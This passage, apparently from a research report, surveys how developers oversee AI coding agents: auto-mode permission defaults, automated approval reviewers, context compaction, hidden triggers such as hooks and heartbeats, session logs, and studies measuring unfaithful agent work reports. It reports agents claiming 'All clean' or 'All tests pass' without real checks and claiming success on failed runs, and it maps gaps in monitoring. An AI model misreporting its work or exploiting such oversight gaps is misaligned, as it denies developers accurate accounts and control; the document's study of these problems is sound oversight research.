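Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The company argued that people approve almost every prompt, and that in a test Anthropic commissioned, auto mode had caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Later versions started terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations that use a special configuration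 for health data. An update dated 22 October added that most other Claude apps would follow the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Because of an update, developers who had never chosen a mode went from seeing routine prompts to seeing few of them. The terminal displays a notice about this once, at the top of the first affected session. People who had already set another default keep it, though some are asked once whether to switch. If the cockpit research carries over, a new default should cause more mode errors than a mode people choose themselves. A single notice is weak protection against these errors, but the status bar shows "auto mode on" throughout the session.

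The label has also changed meaning. When auto mode was new, Anthropic listed pushing directly to the main branch among the actions the mode blocked by default. According to the current documentation, auto mode allows such pushes as long as nothing else about them breaks a rule. A developer who learned early on that auto mode would stop a push to main would be wrong by the autumn, even though her status bar showed the same label.

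### Automated review in Codex and Copilot

Codex has an optional feature called auto-review, in which a separate agent decides on approval requests in place of the user. OpenAI says the agents are separate because the main agent is trying to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer considers actions that would cross the sandbox boundary and certain other actions that need approval, but not routine actions the sandbox already allows.

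The reason a command runs without a permission prompt depends on the product. In Codex with auto-review, the sandbox may have contained the command, or the reviewer may have approved it. If Claude Code is in auto mode without a sandbox, the command ran because a rule, a built-in exemption or the classifier allowed it, and nothing limits what it can reach while it runs.

GitHub made its own version, assisted permissions, generally available on 26 October 2026 in Copilot's command-line tool, the Copilot app and VS Code. When Copilot asks to run a command, use a file path or open a web address, a language model evaluates the request. Requests it classifies as clearly safe go ahead, and the user decides on the rest. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, a blocked action normally goes back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. Copilot users may therefore be interrupted more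 often, but they see each doubtful action before it happens.

Rojas reports that GitHub hasn't published the rules its model applies or how often people later overrule it. Outsiders therefore can't be sure whether the model would classify a push to the main branch as clearly safe. If an unattended script requests both assisted permissions and blanket approval, Copilot uses assisted permissions. If Copilot can't turn them on, it writes a warning to its error output and continues, so someone has to read that output to learn that no model was reviewing the requests.

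Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more. The command `claude auto-mode config` prints the rules that apply to a user's sessions, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* links to the reviewer's policy in a public code repository. But a model interprets Claude Code's classifier rules, which are written as sentences, so a developer can read all of them and still be unsure how the classifier will judge her next push. With a deny rule for the exact command, she knows in advance that it will be blocked.

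### Two reviews of permission systems

Researchers have found similar difficulties across many products. Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed permission systems and compared five commercial agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* summarises their finding that the commercial products often made users choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions by language models, with limited transparency and user control. Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plug-ins. They argued that agent security is mainly a problem of how agents and people interact, because current mechanisms leave users with either approval fatigue or uncontrolled autonomy.

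The criticism of limited transparency fits Claude Code in late 2026 better than the criticism of limited control. Users have many controls, but must check several displays to learn which ones are in effect. They can also avoid choosing between constant prompts and full delegation, at least for actions they can name. With an ask rule for `git push`, the developer could leave auto mode on for routine work and still see the agent's ordinary push commands before they ran. But she would have to know that auto mode allows those pushes by default, and write the rule before the first one.

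## What the agent reads and what makes it act

Permission rules control whether a command may run. The text in the agent's context window largely determines which command it requests, and its triggers determine whether it acts at all. Current tools only partly show users this text and these triggers.

### What enters the context window

In the simulated login-bug session that Anthropic published, the system prompt is the largest item loaded before the user's request. It takes up 4,200 tokens and holds the company's core instructions on behaviour and tool use. The project's instruction file adds 1,800 tokens. Stored memory consists of notes the agent wrote to itself in earlier sessions, such as build commands and mistakes to avoid. The harness also loads the names of tools connected through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. By default, it adds their full descriptions only when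 a task needs them.

The table shows what a Claude Code user sees of each input, based on that session and on Anthropic's current documentation.

| Input | Shown by default | Where to find more |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Users never see it |
| Main instruction files | No | `/context` lists them and `/memory` opens them |
| Rules tied to certain files | One line with the rule's file name | The rule file |
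| User's messages | In full | Already on screen |
| Files read | One line | The file itself |
| Command output | A brief result, such as how many tests passed | The transcript |
| Connected tools | No | `/context` gives a breakdown by category |
| Stored memory | No | `/context` lists it and `/memory` opens it |
| Text added by hooks | No | The hook's definition and script |

The simulation includes no web pages. Web pages are harder to check than local files because their owners can change them, so a user who opens the same address an hour later may not see the text the agent read. Company logs may not record that text either. OpenAI's *Hooks* notes that the Codex hooks that run before and after tool calls don't cover web searches, so a log built from them would omit those searches.

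Users can also add to the context without meaning to instruct the agent. If a Claude Code user types `!git status`, her shell runs the command, and both the command and its output become part of her message to the model. She can see on her screen what the agent received, but text from a hook is easier to miss. In the simulation, a formatting hook runs after each edit and sends the model about 100 tokens that never appear in the terminal.

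### The dispute over file names

The one-line notices were the subject of a public dispute in February 2026. WXLCKNO reports in *Claude Code Update Removes File Path Visibility, Sparking User Backlash* that version 2.1.20 of Claude Code had replaced details of file reads and searches with lines such as "Read 3 files". Users could press Ctrl+O to expand the line, but the file names were no longer visible as the agent worked.

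Developers objected to losing the file names, which they used for security checks and for auditing what the agent had done, according to Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, a summary of press coverage. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one user wrote that seeing the names had often shown when to interrupt the agent and give it more context, which saved thousands of tokens. A count such as "Read 3 files" doesn't support that kind of correction, because it looks the same whether all three are ordinary source files or one of them holds passwords.

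Anthropic defended the change as simplifying the screen so that users could focus on edits and command output. Briefly also reports that the company's own developers liked the reduced noise. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on the forum as bcherny that Anthropic wanted defaults that were good for most users and a product that everyone else could customise.

Cherny's team changed the existing verbose mode, a setting for people who want more detail, to show the paths of files the agent read or searched, but it did not restore the names for everybody. According to a press report quoted on Hacker News, the revised mode would no longer show the model's full thinking, hook output or subagent output, and users would have to press Ctrl+O to see them. Some users complained that "verbose" now meant only slightly more detail than usual.

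Anthropic made a similar tradeoff in a separate change that hid the model's thinking from the interface. bcherny said that most people didn't look at the thinking and that leaving out the summaries of it reduced delays. Users could turn the summaries back on with a setting.

Forum comments don't show how many people relied on the file names, and the user who praised them suspected that most others didn't. How often people look at a detail is a poor measure of its value for supervision, because a file name may matter once in a hundred reads and nobody knows beforehand which one. What a user now sees is unclear from the later documentation. Anthropic's simulated session, in a version from May 2026, describes the notice as "Read auth.ts" in one panel and "Reading files..." in another.

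### How compaction works

Whatever the screen shows, the text that the model receives can change partway through a session. When Claude Code compacts a conversation, Anthropic describes roughly this sequence:

1. Compaction starts automatically as the session approaches the limit of the context window. The user can also run `/compact` or set a lower limit, and the harness compacts some conversations that she leaves idle.
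2. The harness produces a structured summary of the conversation. It covers the user's requests, important technical ideas, the files involved, errors and their fixes, unfinished tasks and current work.
3. The summary replaces the messages. Full tool outputs and the model's intermediate reasoning drop out.
4. The harness reloads the main instruction file and stored memory from disk. The system prompt stays as it was.
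5. The harness rereads up to five files that the agent has used, choosing those modified most recently. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, only its path comes back.

Anthropic's simulation condenses about 14,400 tokens of conversation into a summary of about 1,700. The ratio is illustrative, but a summary that much shorter must leave out much of the original wording.

Compaction also removes some written instructions from the agent's context. These include rules that Claude Code loads only when the agent works on matching files, and instruction files in subfolders. Both return when the agent next reads a file they apply to. A skill, a stored set of instructions for one kind of task, comes back if the agent has used it, but the harness keeps only its first 5,000 tokens and drops the oldest skills if the total exceeds 25,000 tokens. A user who opens the skill file can therefore see a rule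 near the end that the agent no longer has.

### The sentence about the billing folder

After the mid-afternoon compaction, the developer in the running example can't be sure that the agent still has her typed instruction to leave the billing folder alone. The summary is supposed to cover her requests, so it may keep the instruction intact. It may also omit the instruction or reduce it to something like "the user wants to focus on the login tests", which gives the agent a priority but no longer tells it to avoid the billing folder. She couldn't tell which happened from the compaction notice or the category totals in `/context`.

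She may still be able to scroll up and read her instruction exactly as she typed it. Suppose a failing test then leads the agent to a file in the billing folder. The agent may have the most recently edited source files in full, because the harness has just reread them, but not the sentence that limited where it could work. If it edits the billing code, she will think it ignored her instruction, when that instruction may have been missing from what the agent received after the compaction.

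The sentence could have been lost even earlier if the main agent had handed the work to a subagent. Anthropic says a subagent starts without the conversation history and receives a task description written by the main agent. The subagent would have received the information about the billing folder only if that description included it, and the description doesn't appear in the terminal.

She could have put the restriction in the project's main instruction file or in one inside the billing folder. The agent would reload the billing file when it read something in that folder, which is about when it would need the rule. Before compacting by hand, she could also tell `/compact` to keep the restriction. In Codex, a hook can add text when a session starts, and OpenAI counts compaction as one kind of start, so a short script could restore the restriction each time. All these methods keep the restriction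 in the model's context, but only a permission rule would stop the edit if the model disregarded it.

### What can start the agent or change its course

Hooks are borderline triggers because they usually run in a session that is already active but can change what the agent does there.

OpenAI documents Codex's hooks, schedules and subagents in *Hooks*, *Automations* and *Subagents*. Vaughan covers GitHub events in *Codex CLI Triggers* (2026) and messages from a chat service and an issue tracker in *Codex in Slack and Linear* (2026). Periodic wake-ups are most prominent in OpenClaw, an always-on agent that people can reach through services such as Telegram. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains how the wake-ups now work.

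| Trigger | Where to configure it | Where to see it | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in Codex | Settings of the user, project or administrator, or a plugin | `/hooks` | Needs the user's trust, unless an administrator manages it |
| Schedule in Codex | The app, or a request to the agent | The automations pane | The user's default sandbox, usually without approval prompts |
| GitHub event for Codex | A workflow file in the repository | The workflow file | Those that the workflow specifies |
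| Slack or Linear message for Codex | The integration with that service | The message itself | Those of the cloud environment |
| Periodic wake-up in OpenClaw | A scheduled job | `openclaw automations list` | Those saved with the job |
| Subagent in Codex | The user's request, or a mode that lets the agent decide | `/agent` | The current session's sandbox |

A triggered run's permissions can come from the user, an administrator, whoever wrote a workflow file, or whoever created a job. A user can know that a trigger exists without knowing what the run it starts is allowed to do.

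### Hooks

A hook may only reformat a file after an edit. In Codex, a hook can also block a command, rewrite it before it runs, or approve a request so that the user never sees the prompt. If one hook approves a request and another refuses it, the refusal takes priority.

OpenAI's Codex requires users to review and trust a hook before it can run, except for hooks that administrators manage. That trust applies only to the hook's exact definition, so if a colleague changes it, Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. The definition may be little more than the path to a script, so a careful reviewer would open the script too. Hooks from different settings files also accumulate, so if a user and a project each have a hook for the same event, both run.

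In Copilot's command-line tool, hooks run on the developer's machine in the same shell as the tool, according to GitHub's *hooks reference*. They come from policy, user, project and plugin files. The `disableAllHooks` setting doesn't disable policy hooks, so a developer who took its name literally would wrongly expect it to turn off every hook.

A list of configured hooks doesn't show when they run. According to Anthropic's release notes, a 2026 release of Claude Code stopped displaying a message when a background hook finishes, except in verbose or transcript mode.

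### Schedules and periodic wake-ups

Scheduled Codex jobs use the user's default sandbox and, where company policy permits, never ask for approval. A call that needs more access than the sandbox gives fails unless a rule allows that command. If a developer switches her default to full access for an afternoon and forgets to change it back, her scheduled jobs can also change files and use the network without asking.

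The automations pane lists the jobs and their runs. Codex puts runs with findings in an inbox called Triage and archives the rest. An inbox without new items could therefore mean that no job ran or that one ran and found nothing, and the developer has to show all runs to find out which. Jobs can work in a separate copy of the project or directly in the folder the developer is using. OpenAI warns that a job working directly in that folder can modify files she is still editing.

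Users can also create a job without the scheduling form by asking Codex in an ordinary conversation, and skills can create or update jobs too. One of OpenAI's example jobs reads the past day's session files and, where sessions ran into trouble, updates the user's personal skills. Later sessions may load the changed instructions, so a user whose agent has started working differently may have to look through her scheduled jobs to find out why.

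OpenClaw used to make periodic work especially hard to see. In the version documented in spring 2026, a "heartbeat" woke the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The harness sent the agent a prompt to check for anything that needed attention. If the agent replied that all was well, the harness dropped the reply, and the chat history hid both the prompt and the reply, though the stored transcript could still contain them. An agent could therefore have worked dozens of times in a day while its owner saw an empty chat.

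OpenClaw has since turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. Setup can add a job called "Proactive check" to a new installation, which runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider specifies another interval. Users can inspect, edit, disable or delete it like any other job. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* describes a clock badge on conversations with an active job, and a run history from which users can open the recorded conversation. A check that finds nothing can still finish without sending a message.

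Archiving a conversation disables the jobs attached to it, but restoring the conversation doesn't re-enable them. An owner who restores an old conversation may wait for a report from a job that is still disabled.

Another agent, Hermes, can attach a heartbeat, which is a scheduled prompt, to a conversation. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the prompt enters between turns as a plain user message once the session is idle and the interval has passed. The model therefore receives it in the same form as a request the user has just typed.

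OpenClaw also experimented with triggers that nobody had explicitly created. The software extracted possible follow-ups from conversations and raised them at a later heartbeat. An owner would have had to remember her own passing remarks to predict what the agent might do. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, the project removed this feature in version 2026.8.1 and now tells users to create an explicit job instead.

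### Repository events and messages

Almost any event that GitHub's automation service recognises can start Codex. Vaughan lists new issues, new or updated pull requests, failed tests and comments that mention Codex. A developer sets up these triggers in a workflow file, which also specifies the run's permissions. The file belongs to the repository, so one colleague can add a trigger that affects everyone who works there, and that trigger won't appear in the desktop list of scheduled jobs.

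The person who triggers a run also supplies part of the agent's input. Someone who opens an issue, for example, may write most of the text that tells the agent what to do. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Automations as Lightweight CI*, the Codex action runs by default only for people with write access to the repository. A project can also let other people or bots trigger it. Vaughan advises against allowing everyone, because that would expose the project's API key, the credential used to bill it for the model, to abuse.

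Claude Code's cloud routines commit under the name of the person who created them. Someone reading the project's history could therefore think the creator made a change by hand, when she may have been asleep and another person's action on GitHub started the run.

Messages from other services can also start the agent working. A request in Slack or Linear can start a Codex task in the cloud, so a developer who checks only the sessions on her laptop will miss it. OpenClaw can respond to incoming email or to a web request from another program. Its email plugin checks the sender and passes the message to an isolated session, which keeps a stranger's email out of the owner's main conversation.

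### Subagents

A subagent starts during work the user has requested, though she may not have asked for a second agent. In Claude Code, she sees a short notice that it is working and then its result, but not the files it reads. In Anthropic's simulation, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of source code and returns 420 tokens to the main conversation. If it misunderstands a file, the user and the main agent read its conclusion without the original text in front of them.

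Subagents don't all receive the same instructions either. Most load the project's instruction file, but according to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's description, the built-in Explore and Plan agents skip it to save space. The main agent can therefore have a rule that the subagent doing its research doesn't receive.

Codex gives users a more direct view, since they can run `/agent` to switch between active agents and inspect what each is doing. Its subagents follow the current session's sandbox policy. But OpenAI notes that a subagent's approval request can appear while the user is reading the main conversation. The user then has to judge a command from work they haven't been following. Bainbridge's observations about taking over a process suggest that this is when users would make the most mistakes.

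OpenAI's page from May 2026 states that Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, reported a month later that a new "proactive" mode lets Codex start them whenever delegation seems useful, though limits on their number and depth still apply. In this mode, a user who hasn't asked for subagents can no longer assume that none are running, so she has to check.

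### Where a user has to look

OpenClaw comes closest to having a single list of triggers, because its scheduler holds every recurring job. `openclaw automations list` shows the active jobs, and adding `--all` includes disabled ones. Hooks have a separate command, `openclaw hooks`, and plugins can add more hooks. Turning off the scheduler doesn't stop all automatic activity, because OpenClaw can still start a follow-up in the original conversation when a background command finishes.

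The developer in the running example has more places to check in Claude Code. Her nightly job is in the desktop app, any cloud routines are on Anthropic's servers, and hooks are in settings files, some of which come with the repository. A prompt she scheduled inside an old session may also return when she reopens it. If her colleagues also use Codex on the project, she needs to read its GitHub workflow files. Even then, a routine a colleague created under his own account could act on the same repository, and she might first learn of it from the pull request it opens.

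## Session histories and the agent's own account of its work

A developer who wants to know what an agent did can consult the transcript, a log of shell commands, a diff of the changed files, the project's version-control history, a checkpoint, or the summary the agent wrote when it finished. The summary is the quickest to read, but it is entirely the model's own account.

### What each record captures

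| Record | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Messages, tool calls and results, in order | Anything a command did without printing it |
| Command log | Shell commands, sometimes with their output | Files read or edited through built-in tools |
| File diff | Lines added and removed between two versions | Files read, network requests, and changes the agent later undid |
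| Version-control history | Committed versions, with author, time and message | Uncommitted work and the steps between commits |
| Checkpoint | Files as they stood at one moment, so that a user can restore them | Effects elsewhere, such as a sent message or a deleted database record |
| Closing summary | The model's description of its work and the outcome | Whatever the model didn't mention |

Suppose the nightly job installs a new version of a library, finds that two tests fail, and restores the old version. The diff is empty and the version-control history has no new commit, but the command log lists the installation and the test run. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it. If that script contacted an outside server without printing anything, even the transcript wouldn't show it, and the developer would need a separate record of network traffic to find out. A closing summary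 of "no updates applied" would be accurate, but she wouldn't learn from it that the new package had run code on her laptop.

The agent's choice of command can also limit what the transcript contains. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a session in which the agent filtered a code checker's output down to little more than a line with the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages, so nobody could have told from the filtered output whether there were any errors.

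Even a complete record of an agent's steps needs interpretation. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert et al., 2026) proposes using these records to direct reviewers to the decisions that matter most. It cautions that the records alone don't establish that a decision was justified or that the outcome is acceptable.

### GitHub's session logs

GitHub shows the work of its Copilot cloud agent at several levels of detail. According to GitHub's May 2026 documentation, a panel available on every page lists a user's running and past sessions with their status. Clicking a session opens an overview and a log, where users can follow the agent's progress and see the session's length and token usage. The log shows which tools Copilot used and what GitHub calls its "internal monologue". Users can also stream the log in a terminal, send the agent a new instruction,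 or stop the session.

The list includes only sessions that she started or prompted, so a colleague's session in the same repository may not appear. On a phone, GitHub lists the pull requests that agents created for her, so a session that hasn't produced one is presumably missing.

GitHub later added the setup steps to the log, including the start of the agent's firewall and the output of any setup commands the project defines, so users can check the agent's environment as well as its work. The log collapses a subagent's activity by default and shows only what the subagent is doing now, but users can expand it to read the full output.

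Each commit lists Copilot as its author and the person who started the task as co-author, and its message links to the session log. A reviewer who finds a puzzling line can go from the commit to the steps that produced it. Listing Copilot as the author avoids the confusion that Claude Code's cloud routines can cause by committing under the name of the routine's creator. The commits also carry a "Verified" label, which refers to their digital signature and doesn't mean that anyone has tested the code.

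### Colouring code by the edit that introduced it

A commit can combine dozens of edits, which makes it hard to see how a file developed. *FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) presents a VS Code extension that keeps a more detailed history. The Saarland University group built it mainly for researchers who study how people program with Copilot.

FlightRecorder monitors Copilot's log for agent edits and accepted code completions. When it detects either, it saves a snapshot of the files in a separate Git repository, with the time and the names of the affected files. It combines edits made in quick succession into one snapshot. The viewer colours each character of code by the snapshot that introduced it, and hovering over a passage shows the details. Other colour schemes distinguish agent edits from completions or show an edit's place in the history of the current file.

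In one example, a function's core is blue, while yellow and red mark optional parameters added in later edits. The finished function alone wouldn't show the order of these changes. Dick and colleagues suggest that reviewers could prioritize code the agent revised repeatedly, since this may indicate uncertainty or overcorrection.

Eighteen computer science students tried the FlightRecorder extension for an hour, alone or in pairs, and the trial produced valid data from 16 of them. In one session, the agent changed files through the command line instead of the editor's own tool, which left a gap in the record. FlightRecorder also doesn't yet capture terminal commands or web searches as events, and it records an agent's edit before the developer has accepted or rejected it. The trial showed that the extension can reconstruct how code developed, but it didn't test whether the colours help anyone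 find mistakes.

### The Soei study of 45 real sessions

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined how well records of real work support an agent's claim to have finished. The two Intel engineers built a prototype that reads session transcripts and ran it on every VS Code Copilot agent transcript on Khan's workstation. The transcripts covered 45 sessions from April to October 2026 and contained 20,577 tool executions.

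The sessions were divided into episodes, each running from one human message to the next. The agent changed code in 893 of the 2,336 episodes. An episode counted as unverified if the agent ran no check after its last code edit. Checks included tests, builds, automatic code analysis, running the changed program and inspecting a page in a browser.

The prototype identified checks by fixed rules, and the early versions missed many. Khan inspected random samples of 30 episodes and revised the rules, and the share labelled unverified fell from 42.1 per cent to 25.1 per cent. In the final samples, 25 of 30 "unverified" labels were correct, as were 29 of 30 "verified" ones. Khan and Kumar K S used these results to correct the estimate:

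$$0.251 \times 0.833 + 0.749 \times 0.033 \approx 0.234$$

The left-hand product is the share of episodes correctly labelled unverified. The right-hand product adds the unverified episodes that the rules had labelled verified. About 23.4 per cent of code-changing episodes therefore ended without a check (95 per cent confidence interval, 17.1 to 35.7 per cent). The paper calls these audits blind, but all the episodes in each sample had the same label, so Khan could have known which label he was checking.

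Completed to-do items had less support. The agent marked 322 items complete after making edits for them, but it ran no check between the edit and marking the item complete for 186 of them (57.8 per cent). It may have checked some of this work later, since one test run at the end of a task can cover several items. But a developer who looked at the list before then would have seen unchecked work marked as done.

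Neither figure measures how often the code was wrong. The prototype detected whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test still counted as verification. It also missed checks the developer made outside the agent. Formal tests made up only 4.5 per cent of the agent's 3,697 checks, while running the changed program or script made up 40.3 per cent.

Monitoring tools that load only part of a session's history can lose much of this evidence. Khan and Kumar K S considered a limit of 2 MiB (about two million characters of plain English text) per transcript. Only six transcripts exceeded it, but the paper reports that the limit would exclude 48.1 per cent of all transcript data. One passage instead gives 48.1 per cent as the six transcripts' share of the data, in which case the loss would be smaller, because the tool would still load part of each. A tool that loaded only the last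 24 hours would also miss part of the 19 sessions, out of 45, that lasted longer than that.

A developer tracing the origin of a faulty file may need a session transcript from a week or more earlier. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session read a file that the other had last modified, with a median gap of 8.8 days between the two events. A rule that linked two sessions if the second started within ten minutes of the first ending found only six of these pairs.

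Keeping full transcripts creates a security risk, because a developer who shares one to explain a bug could also share a working credential. In 16 of the 45 sessions, 1,326 records contained text that looked like passwords or other credentials. Some may be false alarms, but 208 were high-confidence matches for access tokens, involving five different tokens. Only 44 of the records were human prompts. In the rest, the agent had repeated the text in its own messages or passed it to tools.

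Khan and Kumar K S propose a smaller record that stores events without the text of messages, commands or files. Each entry $e_i$ has a hash, a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel \text{enc}(e_i))$$

Here $\text{enc}(e_i)$ is the entry in a standard format, and $\parallel$ joins it to the earlier hash. If someone changes an entry, the later hashes no longer match. The record took up 15.2 MB, a fifth the size of the transcripts, and contained no text matching the credential patterns. The prototype checked it in 0.34 seconds and detected a deliberate alteration. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the hashes, so the latest hash needs to be stored elsewhere. And because the record has no command output, a developer who wants to know why a test failed still needs the transcript.

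The data come from one developer using one product, and Khan and Kumar K S present the study as a pilot. They haven't yet tested whether separating claims from evidence on screen would stop people from accepting unfinished work.

### Asking the agent instead

A developer could ask the agent what it did instead of reading these records. The model would answer from the text in its context window, which often leaves out the permission rules, hooks and schedules that the harness keeps in files or on servers. If she asks whether the agent can push to the main branch, the deny rule that would block the push may be missing from that text. The text may also not show whether she approved an earlier command or a saved rule allowed it, because the command usually returns the same output either way.

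Questions about past work have similar problems. Compaction may have removed the messages that show which files the agent read this morning, and last night's job ran in a different session. The agent can give a better answer if it opens the settings file or searches the stored transcript. The user can then check which file it consulted and read the relevant lines directly.

A model can also misdescribe the input it was given. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes tests of Claude Mythos Preview for "input hallucinations", in which the model claims to have tools it was not given or invents the contents of a missing input. The document is a third-party summary of the model's system card, which is Anthropic's report on its own tests of the model.

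Even an accurate closing report leaves out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the tool calls the harness logged, using SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to record them. Across 5,115 sessions, a report mentioned on average 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so nobody would expect full coverage. But reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so developers can't use a sparse report as a warning of bad work.

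Reports could also make the work seem closer to the original plan than it was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

$$\text{Rep} = C(R,P) - C(R,L),$$

where $C(R,X)$ is the share of the report's sequence that also appears, in the same order, in $X$. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the work. The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, but the value tended to rise as the agent departed further from its plan, with a correlation of 0.55. The measure is coarse because most reports make so few claims. Still, a developer who approved a plan at nine and reads a matching report at noon shouldn't treat the match as confirmation that the agent followed it.

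### How often the reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports, each from a different randomly chosen SWE-chat session, against the preceding conversation and tool records. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what the records established, though a missing test was not enough by itself. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2 per cent) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 had three or more. Some of these claims were unsupported but not shown to be false, so the share of reports with a demonstrably false statement may be lower.

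Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3 per cent, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." It had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. The tests had passed, but they couldn't show where the code had gone. A developer can catch this kind of error by checking the pull request.

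In the cases they could follow, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average. These times exclude pauses between the agent's answer and the user's next message, when the user might be reading or running her own checks.

In a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to what an agent did. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.6 per cent of these episodes. That share grew over time while the overall rate of problems fell, perhaps because agents improved faster at other things. The study counted false reports only when developers objected to them, so it missed any that developers believed.

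These three studies overlap because they all draw on SWE-chat. It supplied the reports that Yang and colleagues used, all of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, and more than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions. Most SWE-chat sessions come from Claude Code, and the ones Tang and colleagues used date from January to April 2026, so the results may not hold for other products or for models released since.

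Benchmarks allow a stricter test, since a program can check whether the agent completed the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a workshop study by Laksh Advani, used AppWorld, in which agents carry out tasks such as sending email or making payments and record their own success or failure. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent claimed success in 1,425, or 76 per cent. The analysis left out 3,120 runs that ended without a status. It also left out two agent designs that reported success whenever they finished, whose failed runs would have raised the figure. The 76 per cent isn't directly comparable with Yang's 37 per cent, because it applies only to failed runs and the tasks weren't software projects.

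Developers' own tests suggest some improvement. *Section 4a*, another part of the third-party summary, reports "dramatic reductions" in misleading claims by Mythos Preview about its own actions. The model also scored 95.4 per cent for honesty on MASK, compared with 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. But MASK measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false, so an agent that wrongly believes it has fixed a bug could do well on MASK and still mislead its user. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

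A developer could ask a second model to compare the report with the transcript, but the result depends heavily on how that model makes the comparison. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether logged actions supported agents' claims. It accepted 67 per cent of the claims in a sample of 99, while a human reader accepted 36 per cent. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files, not run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

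Yang and colleagues had more success with GPT-6 Astra. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 60 per cent of those they had identified. Their system, FaithDetector, had the same model check each claim against the records, guided by the kinds of errors they had found earlier. It caught 87 per cent, and 91 per cent of its warnings agreed with their labels. Because the same team designed the system and supplied the labels, FaithDetector may perform less well against other people's judgments.

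## What developers say in interviews and surveys

A harness may keep a full transcript and list every permission rule, but these help only developers who look at them. Researchers have begun asking developers what they do look at. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed experienced developers about how they supervise agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined interviews with a survey and concentrated on permission requests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked a larger group how they review an agent's code and approve its actions.

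| Study | Participants | Period | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 interviewees, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work | July to August 2025 | Professional contacts and people they suggested |
| *Let the Agent Do It?* | 18 interviewees and 115 survey respondents | Interviews from June to August 2026, then the survey | Professional networks, Reddit, LinkedIn and other social media |
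| Wu and colleagues | 203 survey respondents | August to September 2026 | LinkedIn, referrals, and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research |

The tools changed between these studies. Claude Code had no auto mode when Dhanorkar and colleagues did their interviews, and auto mode became the default on several plans while Wu and colleagues were running their survey.

### Four forms of oversight

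All 17 of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 used them daily. Most had programmed for seven years or more. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and the researchers sorted the answers into four forms of oversight:

- Control set in advance covers settings, deny lists and standing instructions that limit the agent before it receives a task.
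- Joint planning means agreeing on an approach with the agent, for example by drafting a plan together or dividing the task into small pieces.
- Monitoring during the run means following the agent's actions or reasoning and stopping it if something looks wrong.
- Review afterwards covers reading the changed code, running tests and asking for corrections.

The researchers acknowledge that their before-during-after questions shaped this scheme. The interview guide also has no question about agents started by schedules or other triggers, so the four forms describe only how people supervise an agent they have just set to work themselves.

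People differed widely in how much control they set up in advance. One engineering manager maintained a deny list of things the agent should never delete. An engineer with more than ten years' experience used the default agent mode and had barely looked at the configuration. Another used an agent that a different team had set up, and hadn't chosen its model. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to a habit of steering agents through prompts instead of standing instructions. This habit is also risky in a long session, because compaction can drop a restriction typed in a prompt.

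Developers put effort into planning with the agent so that they would have less to check later. One developer had learned not to leave technical decisions to the agent, because it would decide the same question differently hours later in another part of the project. Some wrote the core of the solution themselves and had the agent complete it.

Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. How thoroughly they did this depended on the code. A developer working on a large shared system read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Asking for corrections added to the work, because the agent might change other parts of the code while making the fix, so the developer had to read everything again.

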